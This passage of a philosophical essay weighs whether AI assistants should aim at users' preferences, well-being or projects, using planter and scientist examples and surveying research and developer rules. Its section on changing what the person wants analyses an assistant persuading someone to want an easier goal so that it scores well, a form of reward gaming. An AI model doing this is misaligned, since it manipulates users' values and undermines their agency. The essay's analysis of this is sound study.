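In the formula U(*h*) = W + *p*·S(*h*), *p* depends on how much she would give up for the project. S sorts histories into successes and failures, based on what counts as success and whether she must bring it about herself. Nobody can sort every history in advance, so the assistant also needs to know her reasons. If a disease kills the oaks, for example, whether a beech wood would still count depends on why she wanted oaks.

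### Inferring values from other values

The planter has never done anything about a tree disease that hasn't reached her county, so her behaviour can't show that she would mind it. This is an example of the value generalization problem, which is that people care about far more than they ever have a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx (2025) describes it in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. He would hate to find a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run from one. Spotify can use the tastes of similar listeners to predict which unfamiliar bands someone will like, but that method is little use for an outcome that is unprecedented or very personal.

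De Font-Reaulx proposes to infer some of a person's values from the person's other values. He starts from Bayesian models of how people infer one another's beliefs and desires from their actions. Suppose Miriam gets a flu shot. An observer infers that she values being vaccinated and, since she believes that vaccines prevent flu, that she values not having flu. From that second value, the observer can predict that she would value other protection against flu, even if she has never used it.

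His formula for the value of an outcome *o* is

V(*o*) = r(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over every outcome *x* that *o* affects

where r(*o*) is the value of *o* for its own sake. The impact on each *x* simplifies to

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) − V(not *x*)] × [P(*x* if *o*) − P(*x* if not *o*)].

The probabilities are the person's own estimates of what *o* would cause, not of what it would merely be a sign of. Suppose the planter values a grown wood at 2 and having no wood at 0. If she thinks a deer fence would raise the chance of a grown wood from 0.3 to 0.8, the fence is worth 2 × 0.5 = 1 to her. A disease that would cut the chance from 0.8 to 0.2 is worth 2 × (−0.6) = −1.2. The assistant can therefore look for disease-resistant saplings even though it has never seen her react to a disease.

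The formula can also represent the planter's reasons. De Font-Reaulx points out that a standard reward learner might conclude that Miriam finds being vaccinated rewarding, but could not represent that she wants it in order to avoid flu. Suppose the wood is worth 2 to the planter, 0.5 for the wood itself and 1.5 because the village children play in it. If the school closes and the families move away, the wood is worth only 0.5 to her. An assistant that had stored only the total would keep spending her money as if the wood were still worth 2.

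The method is more reliable when it reasons from a known project to what would help or threaten it than from actions back to the project. Miriam, for example, might have got the shot because her employer required it. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger wouldn't want a scorpion in the bedroom because nearly everyone values health and safety. But few people want an oak wood in one particular field, so an assistant would usually have to learn about such a project from the person.

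### Asking people what they attend to

People asked directly what they value often answer with a slogan. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, designed an interview to get past such answers. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that are merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second criterion reflects something she cherishes.

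A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviews the person, asking what she pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice. If she answers with a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule protects, when she has lived by it, or what someone she admires would notice. It then writes a "values card", which she can edit, with a title, a short summary and a list of what she attends to.

The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl asking what to do about a possible abortion, and discussed what the chatbot should consider in its reply. The interview produced a values card for 97% of them. Participants then read machine-written stories in which someone moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Where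 most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the whole process.

Among participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Values also carried over between topics, since people endorsed cards written for a different request about as often (38.3% of the time) as cards for their own (38.2%). But the trial didn't test whether the cards predicted anyone's behaviour, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's stories might have swayed people. Participants were also saying what a chatbot should consider when it advises a stranger, rather than what their own lives were about.

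The interview could be adapted for projects. The assistant might ask the planter what she noticed when she chose the lower field over a sunnier one by the road. Her card might list places that children can reach safely and land that was wooded in her grandfather's day. The assistant could learn a good deal from this about her reasons and what success would look like, but the card might not capture her attachment to this wood. A pond could also meet the first criterion, yet after ten years of work on the wood she might not accept one instead. The assistant would therefore need to record the project itself as well as the values behind it.

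Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, make a broader case for what they call thick models of value. They object that a preference ranking leaves out people's reasons, but they think plain text has a weakness too. A system told to "be helpful" still has to guess whether a student with a take-home exam needs answers, an explanation or a refusal. A thick model adds structure, much as a grammar limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. It might

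- restrict what a value can be about or how it is written down, as the cards do;
- require a link to what people actually do or have had to face;
- check that a consideration holds up across many situations and points of view;
- accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission.

For projects, the last check could help distinguish a planter who switches to native oaks after learning about insects from one who switches because of an advertisement. Checking whether a consideration holds up from many points of view is riskier. Honesty would pass this check, but a woman's wish for a wood in a particular field might not, so an assistant that used it to choose which projects to support could discard the most personal ones.

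Edelman and colleagues also describe assistants that would help people clarify what they value and let them inspect and contest the record of it. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, such an assistant might find out that she meant vitality and joy in moving about, not better test results. They call the approach "still mostly theoretical". Their most fully developed example is the moral graph trial, which three of them had run.

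### Life plans without a single score

An interview can bring out several aims without showing how they combine. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a formal way to represent these aims without reducing them to one number. It builds on the capability approach of Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which assesses people's lives by what they are able to do and be.

In their model, a function *v* represents a person's well-informed, considered values. It scores each available way of living separately on every goal in her life plan. Another function, *u*, covers any other preference she may choose by, such as a strong passing desire. Choosing by *u* is fine for picking a pencil, but on bigger matters it can lead her away from her plan.

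Suppose the planter's two goals are a wood and an easy life.

| Option | Wood | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| Dig the whole field by hand | 3 | 1 |
| Dig half the field by hand | 2 | 1 |
| Rest | 0 | 3 |
| Dig the whole field with a hired auger | 3 | 2 |

An option is *maximal* if no available alternative is better for one goal and at least as good for all the others. Before the assistant finds the auger, digging the whole field and resting are both maximal, but digging half the field isn't. An AI system assists with a life plan if it improves on at least one maximal option and, for each of the others, leaves her an option at least as good. The auger does this, but selling the field to pay for a cruise would not, even if the cruise scored 10 for ease, because no remaining option would score 3 for the wood.

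The model doesn't determine whether digging with the auger is better than resting. London and Heidari allow for people whose values can't be measured on one scale, so the planter decides. If she could take time off but works long hours because she finds the work fulfilling, respect for her life plan is a reason not to make her stop. Leaving the decision to her works if she can choose for herself, but an assistant that needs a value for *p* must get it another way, such as asking her to divide money between her own care and the wood.

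The model also distinguishes ends from means. For one person, fishing is part of a good life in itself, while for another it is one of several ways to feel close to nature, and a walk might do as well. An assistant that knows only that both fish on Saturdays can't tell which would accept a substitute.

London and Heidari identify a person's well-being with carrying out her life plan, so they do not treat well-being and projects as separate targets. The options they score are things that she does or is, so a wood that matures after her death is hard to fit into their model. They intend the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, not as something to program into an assistant.

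### Preferences as evidence of values

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the broadest argument for learning what underlies people's preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as beauty, health and honesty, so an AI system that learns only the preferences will have trouble predicting which new preferences a person would endorse.

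Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages. Someone planting a wood, for example, first evaluates how a winter's digging would affect the wood and, separately, her back. She then weighs these effects against each other, if she can, and finally acts. Sometimes people can't rank their options at the second stage. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and material security without political freedom may find that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good either. Preferences also vary with context and change over time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence but a poor target, and that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on.

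They argue that developers already do something like this. People who rate chatbot answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not what they want for their own lives. For a general assistant, the standard would be what a good assistant does. It admits when it is uncertain what someone wants, and it helps her make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It respects the values behind her requests, which can sometimes take priority over the requests themselves, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It may refuse to harm other people.

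This argument counts against taking the planter's preferences as they are, but it only partly supports aiming at her projects. Her values can also include health and comfort, and the argument gives no reason to put planting the wood ahead of protecting her back. The system's aim is to be a good assistant, which requires understanding her projects, among other things. A system that only files her taxes could be a good assistant while knowing very little about the wood. People could also disagree about what a good assistant does when someone is wearing herself out.

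### When the assistant could finish the project itself

Suppose the planter is also writing a history of her village, and the assistant could produce a better one overnight. As with the contractor's wood, this would serve her if she only wants the village to have a history. If she wants to write it herself, her project would end whether she or the assistant wrote the book, but it would succeed only if she did. So S must depend on who did what as well as on what exists at the end.

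In his 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Harvey Lederman considers this problem for humanity as a whole. If machines made every discovery, nobody could devote their life to being the first to discover things. He came to think this matters less than he had feared, because a discovery is valuable for what it brings about. If we learned that an alien had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming, we wouldn't think Fleming's life any worse, since he still saved all those people.

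Lederman thinks work that meets other people's needs makes a life go better in itself. Such work would disappear if machines met every important need. He considers that a real loss, but one that love, friendship and great art could outweigh. People could also take up what he calls artificial projects, such as running a marathon. Here he follows the philosopher Bernard Suits, who described games as "voluntary attempts to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

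Lederman mainly asks which lives would be good, whereas an assistant has to know what a particular person is trying to do. Lederman, for example, was trained "to produce knowledge, not merely to acquire it", and he expects to go on grieving for that work even though he thinks future people may rightly value other things. If a philosopher wants to find an argument first, an assistant that publishes it before she does defeats her project, even if Lederman is right that being first has no value in itself.

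What finishing the work does to a project depends on what the person wanted from it.

| What she wants | Example | If her assistant does it | If somebody else does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A result | A cure for her child | She gets what she wanted | She gets what she wanted |
| To have made something | A history of the village | She has a book but hasn't written it | She can still write her own |
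| To be first | Reaching the South Pole | She can no longer be first | She can no longer be first |
| To be the one who helps | Nursing a neighbour | The neighbour no longer needs her | The neighbour no longer needs her |
| The activity itself | A weekly game of chess | She has no game to play | She can still play hers |

An assistant that leaves a person's work to her still can't protect every project, because someone else may use an assistant to finish first. Robert Falcon Scott was devastated to find Roald Amundsen's flag at the South Pole, and nobody on his own side could have prevented that. People can also want different things from similar activities. Lederman notes that chess is more popular than ever, although a computer beat Garry Kasparov decades ago. But the Go champion Lee Sedol retired after losing to a Google program, because even as the best human player he would have faced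 "an entity that cannot be defeated".

You can't tell from a finished work which kind of success its maker wanted. The Victorian mathematician William Shanks spent his mornings for years calculating a table of reciprocals of prime numbers, which a machine of the 1940s could have produced in a day. Such a machine would have saved him those mornings if he wanted the table, but would have made his work look pointless if he wanted to do the calculating.

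The planter's assistant could ask whether she would be pleased to find the finished history on her desk tomorrow, and then ask about each part of the work. She might gladly hand over the parish records and the index but want to write every chapter. What she delegates is some evidence of which parts she doesn't value doing herself, though she may delegate a chapter only because she is tired. If the assistant is still unsure, it should start with the help that leaves most of the book to her, since she can always ask for more but can't undo having read a draft. When a parent wants help for a sick child, the assistant should start with the most help it can give, because waiting could prevent the child's recovery, which is all the parent wants.

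### False reasons, old aims, harm and privacy

People sometimes invent reasons for what they have done, so an assistant that relies on the planter's explanations may learn a flattering story. Edelman and colleagues warn that a user may also simply accept a system's suggestion, which the system may then treat as her own value. Klingefjord and colleagues reply that values cards are somewhat harder to fake, because people know what to attend to only if they have regularly chosen that way. This is plausible, but they didn't check it against people's choices in their trial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that reasons can justify our actions even if they don't cause them, and an assistant can act on a justification that someone endorses.

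A better safeguard is to treat each reason as a prediction about what else the person will want. If the planter wants the wood for the village children, she should also want a gate and a path, and she should care if the school closes. If she keeps refusing the gate, the assistant should ask her again whether the wood is for the children.

Commitments also change, so a card written when the planter is 75 may no longer be accurate when she is 80. London and Heidari's model assumes that her values stay fixed. The assistant can date what it records and ask again before any large expense, such as another hundred saplings. It shouldn't take an inactive winter as a sign that she has given up, because her back may be sore. Asking again will reveal whether she has changed her mind, but it won't settle whether the assistant should try to prevent such changes.

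Some projects harm other people, such as driving a neighbour out of the village. London and Heidari hold that people have a claim to pursue a life plan only if it doesn't infringe on other people's basic entitlements, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect a good assistant to resist harmful requests. Neither answer settles smaller conflicts. If the oaks would shade a neighbour's vegetables, no basic entitlement is at stake, and the assistant has to rely on the law and ordinary consideration. Knowing the planter's reasons can help, because a wood meant for the children would serve them just as well ten metres further from the fence. An assistant that followed her preferences would face the same conflicts with less information about what she might accept instead.

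The privacy objection is harder to answer. A record of what a person would sacrifice most for is what someone trying to manipulate her would want. The risk grows if the assistant infers some of her values from others, because it may work out things she never chose to tell it. The best reply is that a short interview about one project can replace a good deal of surveillance. The assistant can limit its questions to what a decision requires, and let her read, correct and delete her answers. This reduces how much it collects, but anyone who stole the record could understand it as easily as she can.

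## What an assistant does differently under each target

An assistant that knows what someone is working for still has to decide how to help when the work is making her ill. Take a scientist of 68 who is enrolling newborns in a study of whether an infection in infancy leads to dementia in old age. The results are due in about seventy years, decades after her death. She works fourteen hours a day, sleeps five, and keeps postponing a heart check-up that her doctor wants. She is mentally sharp and knows the risk, and the assistant can ask her anything.

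### The scientist and her heart

An assistant that aims at her revealed preferences goes by what she does. She has picked work over sleep several hundred times, so it keeps her evenings clear for work. After she has moved the check-up three times, it may offer to move it again. If it allows for mistakes, as Russell's machine does, it also makes sure that she understood what her doctor told her. After that, it has no reason to keep raising her health, because she has the facts and has chosen.

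An assistant that aims at her well-being takes into account her heart health, her sleep and the friends she no longer sees. It books the check-up, tells her that she is harming herself, suggests handing half the enrolment to a colleague, and brings the subject up again next month. How hard it pushes depends on how much success after her death adds to her well-being under the theory it uses.

An assistant that aims at her projects asks what the study needs. If the sampling protocol exists mainly in her head, the study depends on her being alive next spring, so this assistant also urges her to see the doctor. The two assistants stop agreeing once she has written everything down and trained a successor. The study could then continue after her death, and an assistant that cared only about the study would let her work herself to death. Nobody would want such an assistant. The formula U(*h*) =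 W + *p*·S avoids this problem because W includes the rest of her life, at the weight she gives it herself.

Suppose the successor is ready, but each extra baby she enrols before the funding ends still improves the study's chances. At full pace, the rest of her life is worth 2 and the study has a 90% chance of success. At a gentler pace, the figures are 5 and 70%. If success matters to her at *p* = 20, full pace comes to 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20 and the gentler pace to 5 + 0.7 × 20 = 19, so the project assistant narrowly supports full pace. A well-being assistant that counts half the study's importance as good for her gets 11 for full pace and 12 for the gentler pace, so it recommends slowing down. If it counts none of that importance, the totals are 2 and 5. The preference assistant infers, without this calculation, that she ranks full pace higher because that is how she works.

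Here, helping with what she prefers also helps her project. That changes when her choices serve the project badly. She might spend her nights reformatting questionnaires when the main danger to the project is that nobody has agreed to store the blood samples after 2050. The preference assistant helps with the questionnaires, while the project assistant drafts a letter to a tissue bank. She may well agree about the tissue bank as soon as she hears of it, and the preference assistant would then help with that too, but it had less reason to look for the problem.

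| What happens | Aiming at well-being | Aiming at projects | Aiming at revealed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| She postpones the check-up again | Urges her to go, and returns to the subject | Urges her to go, especially while the study depends on her | Moves it, perhaps after one reminder |
| A colleague offers to take over half the enrolment | Urges her to accept | Asks whether she wants the study done or wants to do it herself | Predicts her answer from offers she has refused |
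| A fault in the samples comes to light at midnight | Has a reason to let her sleep, and perhaps to say nothing if no one can repair it | Tells her in time to save the samples | Tells her if she usually opens such messages at night |
| She asks for a schedule with four hours' sleep | Objects, and might refuse | Checks whether tired staff make errors, then helps | Writes the schedule |

All three assistants should refuse to fill gaps in her data with invented figures, because doctors and patients will rely on the study. The project assistant has another reason to refuse, since she wants people to find out whether the infection causes dementia and they can't learn that from invented figures.

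Refusing something for her own sake is harder to justify. Only the well-being assistant has much reason to do it, and even it should hesitate. She can write a schedule in five minutes without help. If the assistant refuses, she will probably stop telling it about her chest pains, and then it can't protect her. If its theory of well-being counts self-direction as good for her, it has another reason to hold back. So while she is alive and competent, the choice of target mostly affects what the assistant looks out for, what it volunteers and how often it repeats itself.

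### The assistance game

So far each assistant has known what the scientist cares about. Usually an assistant won't, and Russell's proposal for that situation is the assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a machine act in the same world and share one reward function,

R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ)

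where *s* is the situation, *a*ᴴ is the person's action, *a*ᴿ is the machine's, and θ stands for what the person values. She knows θ. The machine has only a probability distribution over it, but it scores well only if things go well by the true θ. That gives it the reason to defer that Russell wanted, and also a reason to ask.

The planter's assistant thinks it equally likely that she enjoys planting or that she plants for the sake of the oaks. It can leave her to plant, or it can have a machine plant the field while she rests. This example ignores the cost of the machine for now.

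| What the assistant does | If she enjoys planting | If she wants the oaks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her to plant | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Has a machine plant while she rests | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Asks, then does what suits her | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

If the assistant doesn't ask, it can't do better than 3. If it asks and she answers honestly, it leaves her to plant in one case and sends the machine in the other, which averages 3.5. An honest answer therefore adds up to 0.5, and the assistant should ask as long as the time and annoyance of the question take away less than that.

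The value of asking falls as the assistant becomes more confident. If *q* is the probability that she wants the oaks, leaving her to plant is worth 3, sending the machine is worth 2 + 2*q*, and asking is worth 3 + *q*. The gain from asking, compared with the better of the other two options, is the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. At *q* = 0.95 the gain is only 0.05, so if being asked reduces the value to her by 0.1, the assistant should send the machine without asking. This is sensible if the 0.95 is right. But an assistant that has become confident for bad reasons, such as relying on a model of choice that doesn't fit her, will also stop asking, and so won't find out if it is wrong.

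Her answer may be unreliable too. If she correctly describes her own motive with probability *a*, and the assistant starts at even odds and does what her answer suggests, the average is 2.5 + *a*. An answer that is right 80% of the time raises the average by 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a fully reliable answer, and one that is right half the time doesn't raise it at all.

The game also changes what the assistant can learn by watching her. When she had to do the planting herself, she would have acted the same way whether she enjoyed planting or wanted the oaks. Now her choice can show which is true, provided she knows that the assistant will take her staying indoors as a request to plant. If she enjoys planting, she will go out, because digging is worth 3 to her and resting 2. If she wants the oaks, she will stay in, because that is now worth 4. The assistant could still be misled if she stays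 in for another reason, such as a sore back.

### What asking leaves open

The assistant can't determine which target to use by asking about her motives. Suppose she says, truthfully, that she wants the oaks and doesn't care who plants them, and that hiring the machine costs money worth 0.5 to her. Measured by what matters to her, hiring it is worth 3.5, digging is worth 3, and resting with no planting is worth 2. If only a share *c* of the wood's importance counts as good for her, the same three options are worth 1.5 + 2*c*, 1 + 2*c* and 2. An assistant that aimed at her projects would hire the machine, while one that aimed at her well-being, with *c* below a quarter, would advise her to keep the money and leave the field unplanted.

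The assistant could ask her which target to use. This would establish what she has authorised, and she can reasonably object if the assistant pursues something else. But an answer like "look after my health first" tells the assistant what to do without settling whether well-being matters more than projects. If the assistant obeys simply because she prefers this, it has already let her preferences decide between the targets.

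Not everyone has an answer ready, either. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how people's preferences develop through contact with AI systems, reviews evidence that people often form a preference only when asked for it. More people favour a medical treatment when doctors describe it by its survival rate than when they describe it by its death rate. People also tend to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their preference was initially weak or uncertain. An assistant that asks a planter whether she digs for pleasure or for the oaks could therefore help to create the value that the question was meant to discover. If she had never wondered about it, she might say "for the oaks", and that would be true from then on.

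### Changing what the person wants

In the usual assistance game, θ is fixed. If the assistant can change θ, it can also score well by getting the person to want something easier to achieve.

This can happen in some form under every target. A preference assistant could get the scientist used to crosswords, which it can supply without limit. A project assistant could talk her into replacing the seventy-year study with a magazine article, which is much more likely to succeed. A well-being assistant that measured experience could teach her to be content with anything, and one that followed a desire theory could give her many desires that are easy to satisfy. A list of objective goods is harder to exploit because its contents don't depend on what she wants, but the assistant could still steer her towards whichever items are easiest to provide.

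Micah Carroll and co-authors analysed this problem in 2024, and Kanwal and Tran build on their work. In Carroll and co-authors' model, which they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the reward function is part of the state, so an action can change both the world and the standard by which the person will judge it. A designer who uses this model has to say which of the person's successive standards counts.

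The deer fence in the earlier example raises the planter's chance of getting a grown wood, which she values at 2, from 30% to 80%. The assistant could put up the fence, or it could persuade her that she really wants a window box. If persuaded, she would value a flourishing window box at 2 and a wood at nothing, and her saplings would die of neglect.

| What the assistant does | Judged by her wish for a wood | Judged by a wish for a window box |
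|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.6 | 0 |
| Puts up the fence | 1.6 | 0 |
| Persuades her and supplies the box | 0 | 2 |

An assistant that scores itself by what she wants at the end gets 1.6 for putting up the fence and 2 for persuading her, so it persuades her. She will be satisfied when it asks her how it did. If it instead scores itself by what she wanted at the start, it puts up the fence.

Existing methods implicitly favour people's preferences at some times over others. As Kanwal and Tran summarise the 2024 analysis, inverse reinforcement learning favours the early preferences that people reveal while the system observes them, training on human feedback favours how they judge an interaction afterwards, and recommendation systems favour whatever holds their attention now. Favouring early preferences removes the reward for persuading people to change them, but it can also hold people to preferences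 they no longer have. If the scientist decides, after talking it over, that she would like to know her grandchildren, an assistant tied to last year's preferences would keep filling her weekends with enrolment.

Carroll and co-authors consider a cautious rule meant to avoid choosing between standards. It permits a policy only if the policy is at least as good as doing nothing by every standard that might apply. In the table, the fence passes and the persuasion fails, which seems right. But the fence costs £400, and if the woman who wants a window box would rather have spent that on pots, the fence is worse than doing nothing by her standard and the rule forbids it too. Nearly all help uses up something that a changed person might have preferred to keep, so an assistant that followed the rule would often do nothing.

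Kanwal and Tran accept that assistants will influence people and propose to limit how. They describe preferences in four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that make up someone's identity, and general values. The assistant tries to increase the person's well-being over time, which for them includes both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, but only by policies that stay within certain limits. One limit concerns conflict between the layers. If D measures how far the layers pull apart at time *t*, a policy is acceptable only if

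Σ γᵗ·D(*t*) ≤ ε

where γ discounts later conflict and ε is the most the designers will tolerate. Another limit concerns how the person would judge the whole course of events from the standpoint she ends up with.

The scientist's case shows a weakness in each. Her wish for sleep, her goal of enrolling babies and her idea of herself as a researcher are in constant conflict. An assistant could reduce the conflict by getting her more staff, or by persuading her that research was never her calling. Judging by her final standpoint wouldn't reveal the problem either, because once persuaded, she would look back and approve. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and on distorting people's beliefs, and preventing this kind of persuasion would depend mostly on those limits. Their proposal is a sketch of what to regulate, with several ways to measure it, so developers can't yet use it to tell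 a good conversation about grandchildren from a manipulative one.

Some evidence suggests that people give assistants room for this kind of influence. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) looked for people treating language models as all-knowing authorities on personal questions, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger people. They found similar trends in 140,000 prompts from 52 people who donated their own histories. Many donors hadn't realised how often they did this and were unhappy when they saw. The donor group is small, and people don't necessarily adopt the verdicts they ask for. But Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) looked directly for cases in which AI might undermine people's own judgment about their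 beliefs, values or actions. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found that the potential for this appeared to be rising.

An assistant that aims at projects therefore has a particular duty of care. A project is partly made up of years of choices, so a small influence at the start can decide what someone works on for a decade. The assistant can lower this risk by telling the scientist about the tissue bank and the state of her heart without making any claim about what kind of person she is.

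### Several people at once

When a system serves several people, the target affects whom it helps. Suppose a hospital's system has one dose of a medicine that would do 10 units of good for either A or B. A third person, C, is fond of A and wants A to have it, and this wish counts as 3 units. Nobody has a similar wish for B.

If the system adds up satisfied preferences, giving the medicine to A scores 13 and giving it to B scores 10, so A gets it. The extra 3 points come from C's concern for A. If A had four friends like C, A would score 22, and the system would choose A even if the medicine did B twice as much good. Philosophers call this double counting because A's recovery is counted once as a benefit to A and again for every person who cares about A.

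Adding up well-being doesn't necessarily have this result. On Barrett's theory, C wants the recovery for A's sake, so it isn't good for C, and the two patients tie at 10. But if C would be happier by 3, a hedonist has to count that, and A wins again. Defenders of the sum can say that this is correct, since C's relief is a real good that somebody would feel, but it is still hard to justify to B that he came second because he has no friends.

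Aiming at projects doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse. If C has spent three years raising money for A's treatment, and nobody has taken on B's illness as a project, A's recovery would count for more than if C had only wished A well, because it would be the success of C's project.

John Harsanyi, an economist who defended preference utilitarianism, first proposed to exclude antisocial preferences, such as envy and sadism, from the sum. Later he excluded every preference about how other people should fare, which Ronald Dworkin had called "external" preferences. Under the later rule, C's 3 is not counted, so the patients tie, and a neighbour who would enjoy seeing B suffer has no influence either.

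The drawback is that the rule excludes kind preferences along with malicious ones. The scientist wants people who are babies today to keep their memories in old age. This is the main thing she lives for, but the rule gives it no weight because it is a preference about how other people fare. Her liking for good coffee still counts in full. Similarly, the rule would give more weight to a planter who digs for her own enjoyment than to one who digs for the village children.

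Applying the rule more narrowly avoids most of this problem. Harsanyi's exclusion is plausible when a system divides something among people who all have a claim to it, but not when an assistant helps one person use her own time and money. C's assistant can help him raise funds for A all night, and the hospital's system can still ignore how much he has raised when it decides who gets the dose. Cases between these are harder, such as a family that shares one assistant. If two sisters want the house kept as it is for their mother's sake, and their brother wants a bedroom, the assistant has to decide whether the mother and sisters each have a claim to the house, or whether counting all three would count the mother's wishes three times.

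### What developers ask of their models

Developers have written rules that bear on the scientist's case, although they don't frame them in terms of targets. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI made a major revision to its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation and describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". That phrase covers both the oaks and the planter's comfort. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

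In its revised rules, OpenAI rejects both literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should consider how someone might respond if she had more information or a chance to think. It can point out that she may regret an angry email, or that a harder choice would serve her deeper commitments. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as if she had already decided it.

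For the scientist, this means the model would mention her heart, and perhaps the tissue bank, and then write the schedule. That is close to aiming at her preferences, with room for reflection and for her longer commitments. The model treats her well-being mostly as something to bring to her attention. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* had given a reason for this kind of restraint. It explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, but that the company does not want models to pursue it on their own initiative, because training them to decide which instructions to obey by OpenAI's view of what is good for society would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale.

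Mowshowitz thinks the new Spec is much like the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email is one of these, since most people who send one at midnight would agree the next day that they shouldn't have. The scientist's case is harder. She has already thought about her heart for months without changing her mind, so the advice to help her reflect is of little use.

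Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) has a larger role in its models' training, and the company treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Anthropic asks Claude to look for the goals behind a request, respect people's right to make the decisions that are theirs, and care about their well-being, including in the long run. It lists these together and leaves Claude to weigh them. When someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Anthropic wants Claude to weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally err on the side of autonomy.

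Under either company's rules, the assistant would probably warn the scientist, then help her. Anthropic gives well-being separate weight, so Claude would have more reason to ask how she was sleeping even if she had asked only about enrolment figures. Neither company says what well-being consists of or how much a project's success counts towards it, so the models have to settle *c* case by case.

Published rules also state only how a company intends its models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the Spec, and that most of the rules are defaults which users and developers can change. The scientist could therefore tell her assistant never to mention her health again. A preference assistant would comply. A project assistant could comply too, but it would have reason to ask first whether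 the instruction still holds if her illness begins to endanger the study.

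## Acting for someone who can no longer choose

An assistant can check what the scientist meant only while she can answer. After a stroke, dementia or death, it would still have a record of what she valued, but nobody could confirm it, and the assistant would act very differently depending on which of the three targets it aimed at.

### Dementia

Suppose the planter has dementia at 82. She no longer knows why there are young oaks in the lower field, but on fine mornings she walks down and pulls some up, which delights her. At 75 she had told her assistant in writing to protect the oaks, even from herself if her mind failed. The assistant can have the gate locked, or it can leave the gate open so she can keep enjoying her mornings, though the wood will be lost.

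The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interests. We have *experiential* interests in things we do because we enjoy them. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* gives the example of a casual golfer, who doesn't think that people who dislike golf have worse lives. We have *critical* interests in things that make our lives genuinely better or worse. Parents, for example, willingly lose sleep to bring up their children, as *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* points out. Dworkin thought that critical interests generally matter more, and that they still count after dementia makes a person forget them. One of his cases was Margo, a woman with dementia who was plainly enjoying her life. He thought that if she had signed a directive while she was well, refusing life-saving treatment in the event of dementia, her doctors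 should follow it.

Dworkin also argued from autonomy. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (1986), he asked why we let people make choices that we think are bad for them. He preferred the answer that autonomy lets each of us shape a life by our own values. Another answer is that people usually know best what is good for them, but that doesn't explain why we also let them act against what they themselves believe to be their interests, as when a patient refuses treatment so that somebody else can have it. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life by her own values, so on his view her present demands lack the authority of her earlier decision.

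Dworkin's test case is a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions, then has an accident and pleads for one. His doctors expect him to be appalled afterwards if they give it. If he is of sound mind when he pleads, he has changed his mind, and they should give him the blood. If the accident has deranged him, Dworkin thinks they should refuse, because he is in no condition to revoke his earlier decision. Dworkin accepts that, by the same reasoning, when a patient with dementia begs for treatment she once refused, her autonomy requires doctors to deny her plea, although they may have other good reasons to treat her.

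The argument assumes that the patient is still the person who signed, since otherwise one person would be giving orders about another. It also requires that she actually decided to refuse treatment. Dworkin says it isn't enough that refusing would fit her former way of life, because other people would then be constructing her life for her.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, gives more weight to the patient as she is now. In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), she argues that carers should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives. In *Dementia Disability and Advance Medical Directives* (2018), she adds that advance decisions have shortcomings and that we have duties to protect people with disabilities. Her argument is strongest when the directive would end a life that the patient enjoys. It is weaker for the planter, who would lose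 only some pleasant mornings if the gate were locked, though concern for her present well-being still counts in favour of leaving it open.

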